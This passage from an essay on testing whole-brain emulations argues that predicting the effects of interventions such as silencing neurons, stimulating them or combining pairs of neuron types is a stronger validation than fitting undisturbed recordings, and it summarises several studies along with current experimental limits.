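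They then fitted two kinds of network to recordings from these circuits. In the standard network, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The second had biological constraints, chiefly that each neuron could only excite or only inhibit, and that inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. The standard network matched new undisturbed trials slightly better. But when the researchers silenced B, the standard network's area A became active in every trial, whereas silencing B in the original circuits had changed the rate by at most 3 percentage points. Averaged over silencing and stimulation, the standard network's error was 48.5 points, compared with 7 for the constrained one.

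The ranking also reversed with real mice that had learned to lick after feeling a touch on a whisker, although the gap was much smaller. The standard network again fitted the undisturbed recordings better, but its predictions of how silencing a brain area would change the rate of licking were off by an average of 21 points, compared with 16 for the constrained network. In both cases, a tester who ranked the models by their fit to undisturbed recordings would have chosen the one that predicted the effects of intervention less accurately.

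The simulated zebrafish experiment by Lueckmann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The AI-written program that best showed this predicted familiar activity almost perfectly, but it produced false oscillations when the researchers pushed its neurons to their maximum and let them relax. The program that had received the wiring hints followed the true circuit closely, with less than a fifth of the other program's error.

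Models with the same wiring and training can respond differently to the same intervention. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model that agreed with measurements from 26 studies, although its builders had optimized it only to detect motion. *FlyHack* examined 50 trained versions of it. When two groups of motion-detecting cells were silenced, 40 versions kept the tested motion response on at most two of eight film clips, while the other ten kept it on more. Good average agreement with past recordings therefore did not establish what those cells do in the model.

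The tester also has to define the intervention precisely. Silencing a connection in a model could mean setting its signal to zero or holding it at its usual average. *FlyHack* used a quick method to estimate the importance of each connection. Estimates calculated for holding the signal at its average had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects of doing that. When the estimates were calculated for setting the signal to zero, the correlation was only 0.13. A mismatch between the light used on a living fly and the silencing used in the emulation could similarly make a good emulation fail.

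### Perturbations withheld from calibration

*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for intervention tests. It calls a model perturbationally valid if, after a small amount of fitting to a new individual, the model predicts that individual's responses to controlled inputs not used in the fitting.

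They tested the idea on simulated systems that each have two stable states, like a switch. The state x changes according to

dx = (−ax³ + cx + d + bu) dt + noise,

where u is the strength of stimulation and b is the system's sensitivity to it. The other constants set the positions of the stable states and how hard it is to move between them. Without stimulation, u is zero and b has no effect. Two systems with very different sensitivities then behave identically, and no amount of undisturbed recording can tell them apart.

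García Alanis and colleagues trained one neural network on 60 undisturbed systems and another on 60 systems under random pulses of stimulation. For each of 20 new systems, they froze the network and fitted only three numbers, using between 2 and 100 measurements. They then applied a pulse of strength 2.25, though the fitting data had included none stronger than 1.70.

The network trained with stimulation did much better when it had only two to five measurements of the new system. This could have been because stimulation pushes a system into states it rarely enters, or because the training data showed the effects of stimulation. The researchers trained additional networks to test these explanations separately. With two measurements, the average error in the predicted dynamics was 3.12 for networks trained only on the unusual states and 1.61 for those trained only on the effects of stimulation.

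A single pass-or-fail intervention isn't enough. In one example, the network trained without stimulation correctly predicted that the test pulse would flip one system, but it predicted the flip too late, and its predicted dynamics barely depended on the input. Tests with 12 pulse strengths exposed the error, because the network also predicted flips at strengths too weak to cause them. A fly test suite should likewise stimulate a neuron at several strengths.

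The experiment was a very favorable case. Each system had one variable, and the networks received exact values for its rate of change instead of noisy recordings. A model fitted from scratch, with the correct form of equation, did as well after about eight measurements. The test pulse was also within the range used in the stimulated network's original training, although the network's advantage persisted for one pulse just outside that range. The results are therefore weak evidence about real brains, but the point about b doesn't depend on them. That point is also why testers should withhold some interventions. If a builder has used the response to a pulse to set b, a correct prediction of that response shows only that the fitting worked.

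### Why interventions are harder to fake

A builder could also overfit to a fixed, published list of interventions. If an emulation has 1,000 types of neuron and one adjustable output strength per type, it has as many adjustable parameters as there are single types to silence. Its builder might therefore be able to match every effect on the list without getting the circuit right. Recordings can be overfitted too. If every neuron has its own adjustable threshold, the builder can match each neuron's average activity, so that match is not evidence of fidelity.

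But internal tests can constrain each neuron much more tightly. A behavioral test might produce one number, such as how often the fly turns left. A recording made during an intervention can produce a separate time course for each of thousands of neurons. It also leaves out the interface, which can disguise a bad brain model in behavioral tests. Many neurons are active together, so there are fewer independent constraints than neurons, but the fish experiment suggests that these constraints are also useful when the wiring is fixed. *FlyHack* also cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showing that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can often determine what the wiring doesn't.

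The number of combined interventions also grows very quickly. Among 1,000 types of neuron there are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. If the tester can silence or stimulate each member of a pair, there are almost two million combinations, and there are over 166 million groups of three types before counting those choices. At the earlier estimate of 96 flies per situation and 20 flies a day, one person would need about 2.4 million days to silence every pair in living flies. A builder therefore can't collect the answers in advance. A tester needs only a random sample, and 150 pairs would take one person 720 days, or ten people about ten weeks.

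This advantage is smaller if most effects simply add up. If silencing type A lowers a fly's walking speed by 2 millimeters a second and silencing type B lowers it by 3, silencing both may lower it by about 5. A builder who had tuned the model to all 1,000 single types could then predict most pairs without understanding the circuit. The informative quantity is the interaction,

change(A and B) − change(A) − change(B).

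Testers could use a simple control that contains no brain model and predicts the effect of each pair by adding the two single effects. A pair is a useful test only if this control gets it wrong. Many pairs will probably have no visible effect, as with most of the neuron types in the feeding screen, so correctly predicting no effect should add little to an emulation's score. Finding enough informative pairs will take extra experiments, and testers should report the results for those pairs separately from the results for the random ones.

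### What researchers can record and perturb

No recording of an animal's whole brain has been available for such a test. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons simultaneously and individually. As of September 2025, the closest recordings captured about 80 percent of neurons in larval zebrafish and about 50 percent in the worm. These recordings last minutes to hours, usually require restraining the animal, and are often too slow to show individual spikes. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain.

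According to *The embodied brain* (2026), most existing methods of intervention are either too local, such as using light on a few neurons, or too broad, such as a drug that affects a whole region or cell type. Experimenters mostly cannot control a chosen pattern of activity across many neurons. Intervening on pairs of neuron types in a fly is therefore more realistic than intervening on arbitrary combinations of individual cells.

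Experiments on the worm give an idea of what is feasible now. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time and recorded others, covering 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of all the directed pairs among the worm's 302 neurons. These results already place many constraints on an emulation of so small a brain, but its builder can read them in the published paper, so a tester would need new measurements, such as responses to stimulating two neurons together.

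Making a connectome destroys the brain, so a tester validating an emulation of a particular animal has to finish every intervention on that animal beforehand and keep some of the results sealed. Other members of the species can supply more data later, but only about what they have in common with the original.

Many of these tests are impossible in people. Recordings of single neurons come from patients in clinical settings and cover tiny parts of the brain. Silencing neurons with light requires adding light-sensitive proteins to them, and nobody could justify doing that to hundreds of cell types in a healthy person to validate an emulation. Electrical stimulation through electrodes implanted for medical reasons is a limited substitute. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) reports a method that predicted responses to stimulation in recordings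 from inside monkey and human brains, including stimulation at sites absent from its training data. A tester could hold out stimulation sites from a human emulation too, but could use only as many sites as the patient had electrodes.
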